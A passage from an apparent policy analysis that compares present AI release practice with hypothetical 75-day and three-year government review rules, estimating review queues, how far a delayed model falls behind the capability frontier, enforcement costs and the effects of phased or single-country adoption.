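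The 75-day rule could include part of this idea by giving 100,000 people access when testing ends on February 3, 45 days before general release. This flaw would take two weeks longer to appear, but nobody would know that in advance. It would therefore be sensible to keep following these early users after general release, because they would reach the two-month mark well before everyone else.

Sexton's proposal for mandatory vetting also includes tiered release, but it would start with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. That suits a model that finds software flaws, but it would do little to reveal a problem with medical advice.

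### How many models would be in review at once

A longer review also means more models under review at once. The average number under review equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the years each one spends there (Little's law). With 30 covered releases a year, a 30-day review would have about 2.5 models under review at once (30 × 30/365), a 90-day review about 7, and a three-year review 90. The three-year queue would grow by 30 models a year for three years, until the first ones left.

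Thirty a year is a little low for 2026. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, lists 32 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta released between January 1 and August 13, or about 52 a year. The count drops to 22, or about 36 a year, if we leave out the smaller and cheaper versions and count models launched together in one family as a single release. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala separately counted 44 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta by November 18, or about 50 a year.

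| Covered releases | Number a year | In a 30-day review | In a 90-day review | In a three-year review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 30 | 2.5 | 7 | 90 |
| Main models of the five developers | 36 | 3 | 9 | 108 |
| All models of the five developers | 52 | 4 | 13 | 156 |
| All developers on Epoch's list | 94 | 8 | 23 | 282 |

These rates exclude small updates to existing models, some of which would also need review. The averages also hide clusters of releases. TecAdmin lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI released in the ten days from November 9 to 18, more than three times the average load of a 30-day review.

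If testing a model takes 600 days of staff time, the agency can use a smaller team by spreading the work over three years instead of two months. But a longer review adds work, because the agency has to keep each model secure and repeat the tests as methods improve. Assigning even one full-time person to each of the 90 models under review would take almost three times the staff that CAISI's 2026 budget might support.

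Developers would also change what they submit. OpenAI's list of releases shows GPT-6 Sol on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and TecAdmin gives November 17 for GPT-6.2 Sol. If a 75-day review of each model had started on those dates, all three would have been under review in late November. OpenAI would more likely have skipped at least one. Under a three-year rule, a developer might submit only one model a year, which would shorten the queue, but reviewers would have to assess a much bigger change each time.

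### How far the model would fall behind

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or by about 15 points a year since April 2024 in a separate estimate. On this trend, the best score would reach about 170 at the start of 2027, so we assume the imaginary model scores 170.

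With the frontier rising 14 to 15 points a year, the model would be about 1 point behind at release under present practice, which takes 35 days, about 3 points behind under the 75-day rule, and 48 to 51 points behind under the three-year rule. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, which is 44 points below the trend for January 2027. People getting the imaginary model in June 2030 would therefore be further behind the frontier than someone using the original GPT-4 at the start of 2027. With phased permission, 100,000 customers would get the model when it was about 14 points behind, and the public would get it when it was 28 points behind.

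This projection is shaky because it takes a trend from less than two years of data and extends it almost four years past the end of that data. If growth fell back to the 6 points a year that Epoch measured for earlier types of model, the gap would be about 20 points. Also, the index measures general ability, and a particular dangerous ability could improve faster or slower.

If every country adopted the three-year rule, only the developers' internal models would be ahead of the public's. Progress might slow, because companies would earn nothing from new models for years. But if developers kept improving their models at the same rate, they would be privately using systems almost 50 points ahead of anything the public had. That is a strong reason for a rule with a long delay to cover internal use as well.

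### If only one country adopts the rule

A three-year rule in a single country would protect that country from misuse for much less than three years. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model about as capable as the imaginary one by early May 2027. The 75-day rule would end before then. The three-year rule would keep the imaginary model off the market for another 37 months, while attackers could use its equivalent.

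The country's developers would also lose customers abroad if the rule applied to them everywhere. The lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and a model has typically kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. So a model that was the world's best on January 4 would often have lost that position by March 20. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for roughly a year, far longer than any model since. A developer that had to wait three years could hardly expect to be first.

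If the rule covered only sales inside the country, the developer could release the model elsewhere in February 2027. Doctors abroad would then discover the problem with medical advice by April, before anyone at home had used the model, and people abroad would bear the risk. Learning from use abroad is the strongest argument for a long wait in a single country, but it weakens as more countries adopt the rule, since somebody has to use the model first. Most of the benefit would also come in the first few months, so a flaw like this one would justify waiting perhaps six months, not three years.

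### The regimes compared

| | Present practice | 75-day rule | Three-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company's own thresholds; state duties for large developers | A legal definition of covered models | The same definition |
| Length | No minimum; 35 days in this example | 75 days | Three years and 150 days |
| Tester | The company and outsiders it invites | A government agency | The same agency, plus early users if access is phased |
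| Decision-maker | Company executives | A named official | A named official |
| Public voice | None | 30 days of comment, with a duty to reply | 90 days of comment, with a duty to reply |
| Reversal | Mostly the company's choice | A written clause | The same clause |
| Restoration | No published conditions | Tests named in the order | The same tests, if repairs are exempt from a new three-year wait |
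| Enforceability | State fines of up to $3 million for broken disclosure duties | A ban on early release, which outsiders can easily detect | The same ban, with far more reason to evade it |

Either rule would change who decides whether a model is released. At present, a company can release a model despite a bad test result, however long it tested. A duty to answer the public would also be new, as would a reversal clause with published conditions for the model's return. A developer could not bring about any of these changes just by testing for longer.

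The 75-day and three-year rules give the same official the same powers, so they differ mostly in degree. For example, a 90-day comment period would let a small hospital write a better submission than a 30-day one would, but the official has the same duty to answer it under either rule.

Longer testing periods are harder to enforce. If the model earned $500 million a month, the 75-day rule would cost the developer about $700 million in delayed sales compared with present practice, and the three-year rule about $20 billion. A company might accept the smaller loss, but the larger one would give it a strong reason to move abroad, sell the model's work without releasing the model, or lobby for repeal. New York's maximum fine would be too small to deter a company in either case, so both rules would need a court order or much larger penalties.

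A three-year review may finish after the developer would normally have retired the model, whereas a 75-day review only delays its release. If a withdrawn model had to go through the full process again after a repair, the 75-day rule would keep it unavailable for 11 weeks, and the three-year rule would in effect ban it. A legislature that chose the longer period would need a separate, much shorter test for repairs.

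Unlike a closed test of the same length, phased permission involves real users. It also doesn't need to take three years. If the verified-customer phase began after two months of closed testing, the flaw would appear in early May 2027.
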